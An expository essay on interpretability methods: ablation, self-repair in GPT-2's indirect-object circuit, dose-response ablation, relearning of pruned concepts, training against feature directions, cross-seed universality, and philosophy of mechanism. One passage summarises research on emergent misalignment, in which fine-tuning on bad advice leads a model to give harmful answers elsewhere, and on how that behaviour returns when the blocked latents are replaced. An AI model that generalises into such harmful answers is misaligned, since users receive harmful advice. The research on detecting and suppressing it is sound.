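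To find the name movers, the team replaced what each head sends directly to the output with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. This lowered the margin most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. The team also calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is better evidence than a drop in performance alone because it indicates what the heads do.

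The name movers have a good claim to be real units at the level of attention heads. Yet Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts. Wang and colleagues had already identified eight *backup name movers*, which copy the name when the usual heads are missing. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Researchers call it *self-repair* when a behaviour partly survives because other components make up for a loss.

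Gong and colleagues also measured each head's direct contribution, which is how much its own output adds to the margin, excluding its influence on later components.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. The backups' contribution roughly tripled, rising by 1.11, which fits the usual explanation. But the contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17. Before the removal, these heads had on balance pushed against the right name. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that do this, 10.7 and 11.10, which they called *negative name movers*, and speculated that they limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. About half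 of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the documented backup group, and some of it may have occurred because heads stopped pushing against the right name.

A single head's output can be enough to change the answer even when the head belongs to a group whose removal barely affects the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested the same heads with *activation patching*, which copies a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another. The experiment used pairs of prompts that differed only in the names and copied one head's output at a time. Copying the output of head 9.9 alone restored 102% of the difference in margin between the two prompts. Values above 100% are possible because other heads shift the margin the opposite way, and copying head 10.7 gave −54%.

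### Finding the backups

If backup heads contribute little in the intact model, removing them one at a time won't reveal them. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, compares what a candidate head u does with and without the components it might replace, which here are the name movers S.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Remove u alone and record the change it makes, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u removed).
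3. Put u back, remove all of S, and record the new logits, z(S removed).
4. With S still missing, remove u as well and record δ(u | S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed).
5. Score u by how much its effect has grown, E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)), and rank all the candidates.

The function E turns a list of logit changes into a single size. For a change v, it is the average over prompts of

Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

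where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each and their logits change by 2 and 0, then v̄ = 1 and E = 1. If both logits change by 2, E = 0, as it should be, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Because of the subtraction in the last step, a head that matters equally with and without the name movers scores zero, however much it matters. With 141 candidates, the method must evaluate the model on the test prompts 284 times, which took under six seconds on one graphics processor.

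Gong and colleagues prove that a large class of simpler scores can't distinguish a backup from a component that has no effect. Their example is a model whose output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the name movers are in place and 0 once they are removed, and b = 1 is the activation of a backup. A second component, n, also has activation 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing b changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, so any score calculated only from a component's activation, slope and individual ablation effect must give b and n the same value. Once the name movers are removed, the output equals b, so removing b takes it from 1 to 0, while removing n still does nothing.

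On the real circuit, conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup, from the eight documented ones, above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941. Guessing would give 0.5. The best score based only on the intact model reached 0.665, and ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, reached 0.758. The ranking was still imperfect, since its top eight heads included four of the documented backups on average. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage to the task, size of effect on the output and depth, the score was only 0.40. So the method doesn't just find heads that respond to any disturbance of similar size.

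The proof covers scores based on those three quantities, and other evidence from the intact model can still identify a backup. The documented backups attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by this attention alone gives 0.96. But researchers have to know in advance to look for attention to that name, and in a circuit nobody has studied, they usually don't.

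To test whether the backups' response preserves the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the documented backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. In twelve other tests on four mechanisms, the scores agreed in direction with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

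### Recruitment or standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the components that seem to step in as backups after an ablation were already counteracting part of the removed component's signal, rather than sitting idle until something failed. On its account, the ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

Suppose one component writes 4 into the residual stream and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever that component writes, so the output is 4 − 2 = 2. Removing the component lowers the output by only 2, because the neuron's −2 disappears along with it. As in self-repair, this drop is smaller than the component's own contribution of 4, but the neuron has not switched on or changed its rule.

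To test the idea, the researchers asked four language models whether simple factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. They first looked for the neurons that carried the verdict, and found one in Llama-3-8B and two each in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Giving these neurons the values they took on the partner statement cut the models' preference for the right verdict by 52.7% to 56.6%.

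One neuron carried over half of an effect in a model with eight billion parameters. That seems to make it a strong candidate for a primitive, but a bottleneck that passes on a finished answer would give the same result. The experiment doesn't show how the model reached the verdict before the information got to that neuron. It also reversed the neuron's signal instead of removing it, which is a harsher test.

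The researchers then varied the signal gradually. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and d is half the difference between its value on the current statement and its value on the partner, they set the neuron to

m + λd,

where λ is the *dose*. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. For a neuron that is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, m = 4. On the true statement d = 2, so setting the neuron to zero amounts to a dose of −2, well past a full reversal. On the false statement d = −2, and the same zero amounts to a dose of +2, which exaggerates the neuron's usual signal. This is why the paper describes standard ablations as doses that nobody chose.

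At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later direction r contributed to the right verdict, by swapping in the value r takes on the partner statement and recording the loss. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what r contributes when the earlier neuron carries no signal, and γ is how strongly r responds to that signal. The paper calls a direction with positive γ a *relay* and one with negative γ a *counterweight*. For one neuron in Gemma, tested on true statements, own was −0.33 and γ was −0.73. The neuron therefore contributes −1.06 when the signal is at its normal strength, −0.33 when it is removed and +0.40 when it is reversed. Someone comparing only the first two numbers would see the contribution rise by 0.73 after an ablation and might well conclude that the network had recruited the neuron.

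Of 81 directions that the earlier neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

A component that really switches on should produce a different curve, one with a threshold. In max(a, b) with b = 4, b's contribution stays at zero as a falls from 5 to 4, then grows as a falls further. The directions in the four models showed no such threshold. The backups in GPT-2 small didn't either when Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. The extra damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, which is nearly a straight line and doesn't start at zero.

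*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also tested the indirect-object circuit directly, by varying the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had by far the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. This fits the earlier observation that much of the compensation came from outside the backups. Two heads that Wang and colleagues list as backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. Yet Gong and colleagues use 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. The two results could both be right, because Gong and colleagues removed three heads and measured direct contributions, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* varied two heads and measured total effects.

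A component with a negative slope can still help the right answer. For example, a head with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.2 normally and 0.3 once the signal is gone, so it helps in both cases. The backups as a group seem to behave this way, since they contributed +0.57 in the intact model.

The paper reports several limits. The main experiments cover one task, with the answer read at a single token. The response follows a straight line only between a normal and a fully reversed signal, and levels off beyond that range. Even within that range, a slightly curved line predicted the untested doses considerably better, so the results support a smooth response more than an exactly straight one. In the indirect-object test, leaving out the normal dose changed which heads passed.

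The claim that these components respond smoothly, without a switch, seems well supported for the cases tested. The compensation is still real, since holding the backups fixed lowered the margin. On either account, it is hard to judge whether a component is a primitive by removing it, because the damage also depends on how everything downstream responds.

### One feature, many carriers

Redundancy can also arise within a single feature. Suppose ten neurons each write 0.1 along the same direction, and a later neuron fires whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Removing any one of the ten leaves a total of 0.9, so the later neuron still fires. Removing the direction from the layer's output removes all ten contributions, so the later neuron never fires.

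Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found this pattern in a small language model built so that some of its units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates punctuation and common words like "the" from content words like "Nintendo". Removing this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001, or about 0.1% in the typical probability of the right token. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, and 228 times as much for a unit that tracks sentence boundaries. The damage was concentrated at the positions where one would expect it, and in the sentence-boundary case it was 4.2 times as large there.

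Oskin concludes that researchers should remove directions rather than units, or they will systematically underestimate how important features are. The advice is sensible for a network with this much redundancy, but random directions are a weak control, so the ratios make the evidence look stronger than it is. The concentration of the damage is more persuasive. If Oskin's account is right, the neuron was too small a unit here, and being able to remove it is little evidence about whether the feature matters.

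Whole layers showed a milder version of the same effect. Removing the logical units from any one of the deeper layers did little harm. Removing them from every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5. But removing an equal number of ordinary units from each layer raised the loss by 4.63, so most of the damage isn't specific to the logical units.

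Claims that features are redundant also need checking. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations during the indirect-object task, using sixteen names. For each name, at least one latent was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when that name was the other one in the sentence. Removing one of these latents lowered the margin by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing fifteen of them together lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model was still right on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute individually but are not collectively necessary, because the network can reach the answer in other ways.

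These results can be explained without other routes. The top ten latents belong to ten different names, so on any given prompt at most one of them is the latent for the right answer. If each of the sixteen names is the answer equally often, removing all ten should lower the average margin by about 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42, close to the observed drop of 0.39. The joint removal was in effect a single removal on each prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone removed everything that carries the name "Mary". Even a loss of 0.67 would barely change accuracy, because the margin starts at 3.71.

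The same experiments contain a better example of necessity changing while representation stays nearly the same. When Munigety reworded the prompts ("it was John who handed a drink to"), the latents still detected the same names and were almost as active as before, but the average damage from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

### Transistors and video games

A part can also be indispensable without being a unit of the computation. The clearest demonstration comes from a machine that people designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", then removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would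 still run.

A little under half of the transistor removals had no effect on any of the three games, and about as many stopped all three. The remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. The chip's transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. But if only one of the three games uses a particular instruction, a transistor needed only for that instruction will look specific to that game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call it a Donkey Kong transistor, for example. Testing a fourth game that used the same instruction would show that the transistor isn't specific to one game.

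Transistors are real units of an electronic circuit, but they aren't units of Donkey Kong, whose variables include the player's position and the number of lives left. No single transistor stands for either of these, and the program could run on a chip with a different layout. Removing transistors did not reveal this difference in level, even when the damage was specific to one game.

The comparison with neural networks is limited because training tends to produce overlapping and redundant components, while a chip designer has reasons to avoid waste. Researchers can also do more to a network than delete components, as the patching experiments on name movers show. The lesson applies most directly to studies that remove a component, see one task fail and name the component after that task. Li and Subramani's shared components in Llama-3.2-3B are much the same case, since a researcher could have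 mistaken any of them for an addition component.

### Components and background conditions

Other indispensable parts don't take part in the behaviour at any level. A person whose heart stops can't complete a memory task, but nobody would list the heart in an explanation of how people remember words. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes the *components* of a mechanism from the *background conditions* it needs in order to work. The heart's pumping is a background condition for memory tasks, while the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in forming memories, is a component of the mechanism behind many of them.

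A test that only removes things can't draw this line, because stopping either one ruins performance. Craver's proposal, *mutual manipulability*, requires influence in both directions. Something is a component of a mechanism for a behaviour if

- it is a part of the system that produces the behaviour;
- some suitable intervention on the part changes the behaviour; and
- some suitable intervention on the behaviour changes what the part does.

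Giving someone a list of words to memorise changes activity in the hippocampus, and disturbing the hippocampus changes how well they remember the list. Stopping the heart also affects memory, but which list the person memorises makes no relevant difference to the heart.

The test also applies to neural networks. Name movers pass because changing the correct name changes what they write, and changing what they write changes the model's answer. Removing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B makes the model collapse, but they stay nearly constant across inputs, so they look much more like the heart. The phrase-boundary directions in BERT fail the other half of the test, at least on inputs where the word to be predicted is visible, because they change with the sentence but deleting them does no harm.

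Mutual manipulability also handles redundancy better than ablation does, because the test is whether *some* change to a part affects the behaviour. When a = b = 5, setting a to 0 in max(a, b) leaves the output at 5, but raising a to 8 changes it to 8. The same is true of b, so both inputs pass the test even though neither is necessary.

In *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) object to the third condition. They argue that a behaviour consists of the activity of its parts, so nobody can intervene on the behaviour as a whole without also intervening directly on some of the parts. An experiment that seems to show the behaviour influencing a part might only show that the same intervention affected both, which isn't evidence of influence on the usual definition of an intervention. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) accept much of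 this and recast the test in terms of causes that lie between a mechanism's input and its output. In their version, an experimenter changes the input and checks whether the part responds, then changes the part and checks whether the output responds.

The revised test suits a neural network well, since the prompt is separate from the components that process it. But even a background condition can respond to some changes in the input, as when a difficult memory task raises a person's heart rate. We therefore also have to check whether the response is specific, and whether small changes in the part lead to correspondingly specific changes in the behaviour. This makes the line between components and background conditions partly a matter of degree.

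The mutual manipulability test is also too permissive to identify primitives, although it can exclude the heart from an account of memory. In the hand-built network that classifies eggs and cubes, the only variables are colour and shape, but the test can't be used to pick them over the diagonal direction that points to "red cube", which passes both halves. Switching the image from a red cube to a blue egg changes how far the activation extends along the diagonal, and changing that extent changes the network's answer.

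## Reorganisation: whether a removed feature returns, moves or is replaced

All the tests so far take a trained network as it stands. Further training can change which parts of a network carry a function. This is *reorganisation*, and because of it "this feature cannot be removed" can mean at least three things:

1. This network needs the feature while its weights stay frozen.
2. This network needs the feature even after further training.
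3. Any network that does the task needs the feature.

An ablation tests only the first claim. Suppose a network tells waterbirds from landbirds by computing

output = 0.2 × shape + 0.8 × background,

where shape and background are both +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and always agree in the training photographs. The output for a waterbird is 1. Setting the background to zero lowers it to 0.2 and raises the squared error from 0 to 0.64, so the frozen network needs the background. But if training continues with the background held at zero, gradient descent raises the weight on shape towards 1 and the error disappears. The first claim is true of the background and the second is false. The third is false too, since the retrained network does the task without it.

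Holding the background at zero during training is essential here. If researchers remove a feature once and then train freely, its return shows that training tends to produce it again, but the network might have worked without it.

A single successful network without the feature would refute the third claim. Proving the claim requires an argument from the task itself, because finding the feature in many networks doesn't rule out a network that works without it. For example, any network that multiplies a and b correctly must carry information about a from input to output, because when b = 1 the answer is a. That information can take different forms, since a network could represent a directly or (for positive numbers) represent log a and add it to log b.

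### Relearning a pruned concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied what happens when a model is retrained after a concept is removed. They fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responds to place names than to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task. As a control, they pruned random neurons in one of the models, DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. A perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

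| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons | DistilGPT2, location neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT depended on the pruned neurons while its weights were frozen, but after two epochs of retraining it performed almost as well without them. Other neurons now represented the concept of a place, so in philosophers' terms the content had survived a change of vehicle. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top five words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight "Bronze" had returned. The last layer's share of the neurons most associated with places fell from 22% to 9%,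 while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%.

The recovery is clear, but the evidence that a specific concept was removed and then returned is weaker. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did much more damage than pruning location neurons. In DistilBERT, F1 fell by about 95% on place names and 96% on names of all kinds, so the pruning seems to have damaged the model's ability to label names in general. The ranking also compares neurons only within one network, so some will rank highest even if the network represents places weakly.

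### Remove and retrain

An older test keeps the feature removed during training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced *remove and retrain*, or ROAR, to evaluate methods that rank pixels by their importance to an image classifier. Researchers replace the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value throughout the dataset, train new networks on the altered images and measure their accuracy. Because the networks trained on such images, a drop in accuracy should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar input. On artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, when the removal reached the informative ones.

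*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For three ranking methods, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. The methods could be ranking pixels badly, or they could be describing what the original classifier relied on, since a new network can learn to use other pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR scores a series of retrained models, so its results reflect the dataset more than any one model. ROAR is therefore closer to a test of the third claim than of the first.

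Redundancy also limits ROAR, since accuracy may not fall until every pixel carrying the same information is gone. ROAR removes parts of the input, so no layer can recover the information lost with them. But deleting a direction inside a network leaves the information in the input, and with further training the network can learn to represent it elsewhere.

### Training against a direction

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this with real photographs of birds. In their 2,066 training images, waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%, about the same as guessing. The team then penalised the classifier for relying on the direction that separates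 the two backgrounds, recomputing that direction regularly during training. Worst-case accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, so a network can classify the birds accurately without relying on the background.

When they kept penalising the original direction instead, the network began to represent the background along a different one. Their analysis of a simple linear model explains why. An encoder turns an input x into Wx, a fixed projection P deletes one direction, and a reader w produces the output ŷ = w·(PWx). Let x_u be the unwanted feature, W_u the column of W that writes it, and δ the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Gradient descent then changes W_u at the rate

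dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E(δ x_u),

where E is the average over the training data.

For example, suppose the correct output is x_c + 0.5x_u, where the core feature x_c and x_u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder writes x_c along the first axis and x_u along the second, and w = (1, 0.5). Deleting the second axis leaves the output x_c, an error of −0.5x_u. With a loss of half the squared error, E(δ x_u) = −0.5. Since Pw = (1, 0), the rate is (0.5, 0), so a training step of size 0.1 writes 0.05x_u along the first axis and changes nothing on the deleted axis. Because x_u grows back along the axis from which the reader gets x_c, deleting it again at this stage would also damage x_c.

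The rate at which a removed feature returns depends on how well it predicts the remaining error, not on whether the network could eventually reduce that error in another way. This affects how we interpret the feature's return.

Repeatedly deleting the rebuilt direction doesn't necessarily remove the feature either. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small nonlinear network, with a single seed. When they recomputed the deleted direction every 20 steps or more, a linear encoding grew back between updates. When they recomputed it every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe could read the feature almost perfectly. Accuracy was 0.80, and no network could exceed 0.652 without the feature, so the network still used it, though not as a direction. Under some penalties in the bird experiments, by contrast, the final layer stopped representing the background at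 all.

Replacement can also happen within a dictionary of features. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad answer, such as wrong financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They found 20 sparse autoencoder latents in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could cause or suppress this behaviour, and added a fine-tuning penalty for changes that pushed them in the harmful direction. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. A more moderate penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data and lowered performance on the intended task by about 4%.

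With more epochs of fine-tuning, the misalignment gradually returned, even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalised one. Its return therefore didn't depend on changes in those later layers. Copying the original model's activations into the penalised layer for each generated word eliminated the misalignment. A new search of that layer found other latents that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both sets together kept misalignment lower. Other directions in the same layer had probably replaced the penalised latents.

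Removing a feature during training sometimes has a lasting effect. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a model that had picked up an unwanted behaviour from examples warning against it. Setting four associated latents to zero while the model ran left the behaviour at 88%, so the frozen network did not need them to produce it. Fine-tuning with the identified features set to zero reduced the behaviour to 0%. Running the same fine-tuning without blocking the features would show how much of that drop the blocking caused.

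Experimenters can also choose where a feature goes. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026), training moved selected features into 16 of a model's 3,072 dimensions. Probes on the other 3,056 dimensions then became worse at detecting those features, while accuracy on a feature left out of the procedure fell by 1.6 points. The move was incomplete, since some information remained outside the 16 dimensions. But if training can move a feature to a location the experimenter chooses, the task can't require its original location.

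### Learning a second task

The second claim also depends on which task the further training uses. If a network learns a new task that doesn't require a feature, losing the feature is weak evidence of whether the old task needed it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish two ways this can happen.

A feature may move while later layers keep reading its old direction. If it moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a reader at (1, 0) gets nothing, although the layer still represents the feature as well as before. Adjusting the reader restores performance. Alternatively, the feature may lose *capacity*, which measures how cleanly the layer represents it. For a feature vector φ₁, whose length is the strength of the encoding, capacity is

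C₁ = (φ₁·φ₁)² / Σⱼ (φ₁·φⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all the features, including the first. With φ₁ = (1, 0) and one other feature at (0.6, 0.8), C₁ = 1/1.36 = 0.74. If φ₁ fades to a tenth of its length, C₁ falls to 0.03, and no later layer can make up for the loss.

Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five pairs of object classes in turn and tracked its features. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as it learned later ones. They then built new readers aligned with the moved features, which restored accuracy for the first pair but barely helped for the others. The loss of accuracy seems to have come more from features fading than from features moving, though they tested only one small network and their method for tracking features is approximate. Their theory predicts that a feature the new task never activates will stay where it is, unless something like weight decay (a routine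 penalty on large weights) shrinks it. In that case, the feature's survival is not evidence that it is important, because nothing in the new training pushed it to change.

### Networks trained from different seeds

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights provide evidence on the third claim. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of GPT-2 small trained from scratch. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 5 million tokens. From that correlation they subtracted the best one they could get after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference, its *excess correlation*, was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best real match is 0.80 and best mixed match is 0.25 has an excess correlation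 of 0.55 and counts as universal.

Only 5.71% of neurons qualified at the last checkpoint studied. The figure was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which introduced the measure, found 4.16% in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing the others. The few neurons that recur may therefore matter most, although the effect was by far the largest in the first layer, and zeroing a neuron removes its average activation as well as its variation. Mean ablation, which keeps the average, would show how much of the damage came from lost information.

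Two networks can share features even when few of their neurons match. For example, one network might represent colour along (1, 0) and shape along (0, 1), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two colour directions have a cosine of 0.6, but a single rotation lines up both pairs exactly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m that networks trained from different seeds share features up to a rotation. The claim needs independent evidence about which feature each direction represents, since some rotation will always match one pair of perpendicular directions to another.

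Different model families also seem to have a lot in common. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated activations from four families into one shared space and trained a single sparse autoencoder there. The shared autoencoder kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the benefit of separate ones, where the benefit is how much better a reconstruction performs than replacing the activation with zero. This baseline is generous, because if zeroing raises the loss by 10, a separate autoencoder by 0.2 and the shared one by 0.6, the shared one keeps 96% of the benefit while raising the loss three times as much. The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two large dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds matched on only 54.5% of their latents.

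*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* distinguishes strong universality, the claim that all models necessarily converge on the same fundamental primitives, from a weak version. The strong version is close to the third claim. The weak version holds that models with similar tasks, data and architectures develop similar features. Barez and colleagues find support for weak universality in features and circuits that recur across models, but consider the evidence for shared representations fragile, partly because the answer depends on the measure. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which the evidence for overall convergence was weak, but models still tended to represent the same inputs as close neighbours. Even for a task as simple as modular addition, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes an earlier finding that networks learn quite different circuits.

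The weak version is better supported, but it doesn't imply that the task requires the shared features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that convergence may ultimately come from structure in the data. For example, a hundred networks trained on the bird photographs might all learn to use the background, even though bird classification doesn't require it.

### When a feature comes back

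The task may require a feature that returns after removal, or the feature may just be the easiest way to reduce errors on the training data. The linear model predicts regrowth in both cases. Keeping the feature removed can distinguish them, because performance should stay low only if the task requires the feature.

For the bird photographs, the second explanation is clearly right. It also fits emergent misalignment, since a model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming harmful elsewhere, and mostly did so under a moderate penalty. The location names in DistilBERT are different because a model can't label places correctly without distinguishing them from other names. This information had to return in some form for performance to recover, but it didn't have to return in the neurons that originally carried it.

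### When another feature takes its place

If a different feature takes over, the original may never have been basic. It could have been one of several features carrying the same signal, or a fragment of a larger unit. The misalignment latents could be an example, since other directions in the same layer could also steer the behaviour.

But the original may have been basic to that network only. Suppose a network multiplies 6 by 2 by adding their logarithms. Researchers block the logarithms and continue training, and the network learns to use sums and differences instead:

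((6 + 2)² − (6 − 2)²) / 4 = (64 − 16) / 4 = 12.

The logarithm of 6 was a variable in the first computation even though the second doesn't contain it, just as rewriting a program doesn't change what variables the old version had.

To choose between these explanations, researchers have to check whether the replacement was already performing part of the removed feature's function in the original network. If it was, the removed feature was probably too small a unit to count as the primitive. If the replacement appeared only during retraining, it is little evidence against the removed feature having been a primitive. A computational primitive belongs to a particular network's computation, so a feature can be one even if the second and third claims are false of it.

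### Robustness and shared assumptions

A feature that keeps turning up across seeds or methods still seems more likely to be real. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that we have reason to think something is real if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. A standard illustration is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on molecules in the early twentieth century. He compared estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance, based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, radioactivity and the blue of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, which would be a strange coincidence if there were no molecules.

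The argument depends on the methods failing for different reasons. Suppose each of three methods has a 10% chance of reporting a unit that isn't there. If their errors are independent, all three will make the same mistake 0.1% of the time. But if half of each method's errors come from one shared assumption, all three will be wrong together at least 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Wimsatt recognised this problem and discussed biological models whose agreement came from a shared simplification.

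A linear probe, a difference between average activations and a sparse autoencoder all describe a property with directions, so their agreement can't show that a direction is the right kind of unit. In their bird experiments, Fel and colleagues removed linear information about the background from a middle layer. The original direction then scored 0.44 at detecting the background and a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both results wrongly indicated that the background was gone. A nonlinear probe on the same layer scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again within two layers.

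Networks trained from different seeds are not fully independent either, since they share their data, architecture and training method. Agreement among them is good evidence that a feature isn't an accident of one training run. To show more, researchers would need to vary what the networks share, above all the data, as the test photographs of birds on the "wrong" backgrounds did.

Even real independence would support only the claim that a feature exists, not that it is primitive. Perrin's molecules passed Wimsatt's test very well, even though they are made of atoms.

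## Coordinate axes: why many directions can look equally indispensable

Researchers have to choose a direction before they can ablate it. Even if a layer's activations vary in only two dimensions, that plane contains infinitely many directions, and many of them may turn out to be indispensable when ablated. If so, finding that the chosen direction is indispensable is weak evidence that it is a variable of the network's computation.

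### Rotating a layer

A linear layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix of weights W. Let Q be any rotation of the activation space and Qᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Then

Wh = (WQᵀ)(Qh).

If Q is a rotation, a second network that holds Qh instead of h, and has weights WQᵀ instead of W, gives exactly the same output on every input. For example, if h = (3, 4) and W = (1, 2), the output is 3 + 8 = 11. A rotation that turns h into (5, 0) turns the weights into (2.2, 0.4), and the output is still 11. On this input, the first network seems to combine two signals and the second to pass on only one.

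A set of axes for a space is a *basis*. A layer has a *privileged basis* if the network's operations treat some axes differently from rotated ones. The equation above contains no such operation.

### Equal costs at every angle

Suppose h = (a, b), where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 equally often. Let v be the unit direction at angle θ to the a-axis, so v = (cos θ, sin θ). Removing v subtracts (v·h)v from h. If the next layer has to recover both a and b, the expected squared error is

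E(a cos θ + b sin θ)² = cos²θ + sin²θ + 2 sin θ cos θ E(ab) = 1,

because E(ab) = 0. Removing the a-axis costs 1, and so does removing any mixture of a and b. Someone who happened to test (0.6, 0.8) would find it exactly as necessary as either of the real variables.

If the next layer uses only a, the first entry of h, then removing v changes that entry by (a cos θ + b sin θ) cos θ. The expected square of this change is cos²θ, so the 45-degree mixture still looks half as necessary as a itself. Researchers get a different curve if they instead score accuracy by checking whether the first entry still has the same sign as a.

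| Angle from the a-axis | Cost if both are needed | Cost if only a is needed | Accuracy on the sign of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 30° | 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 45° | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 60° | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
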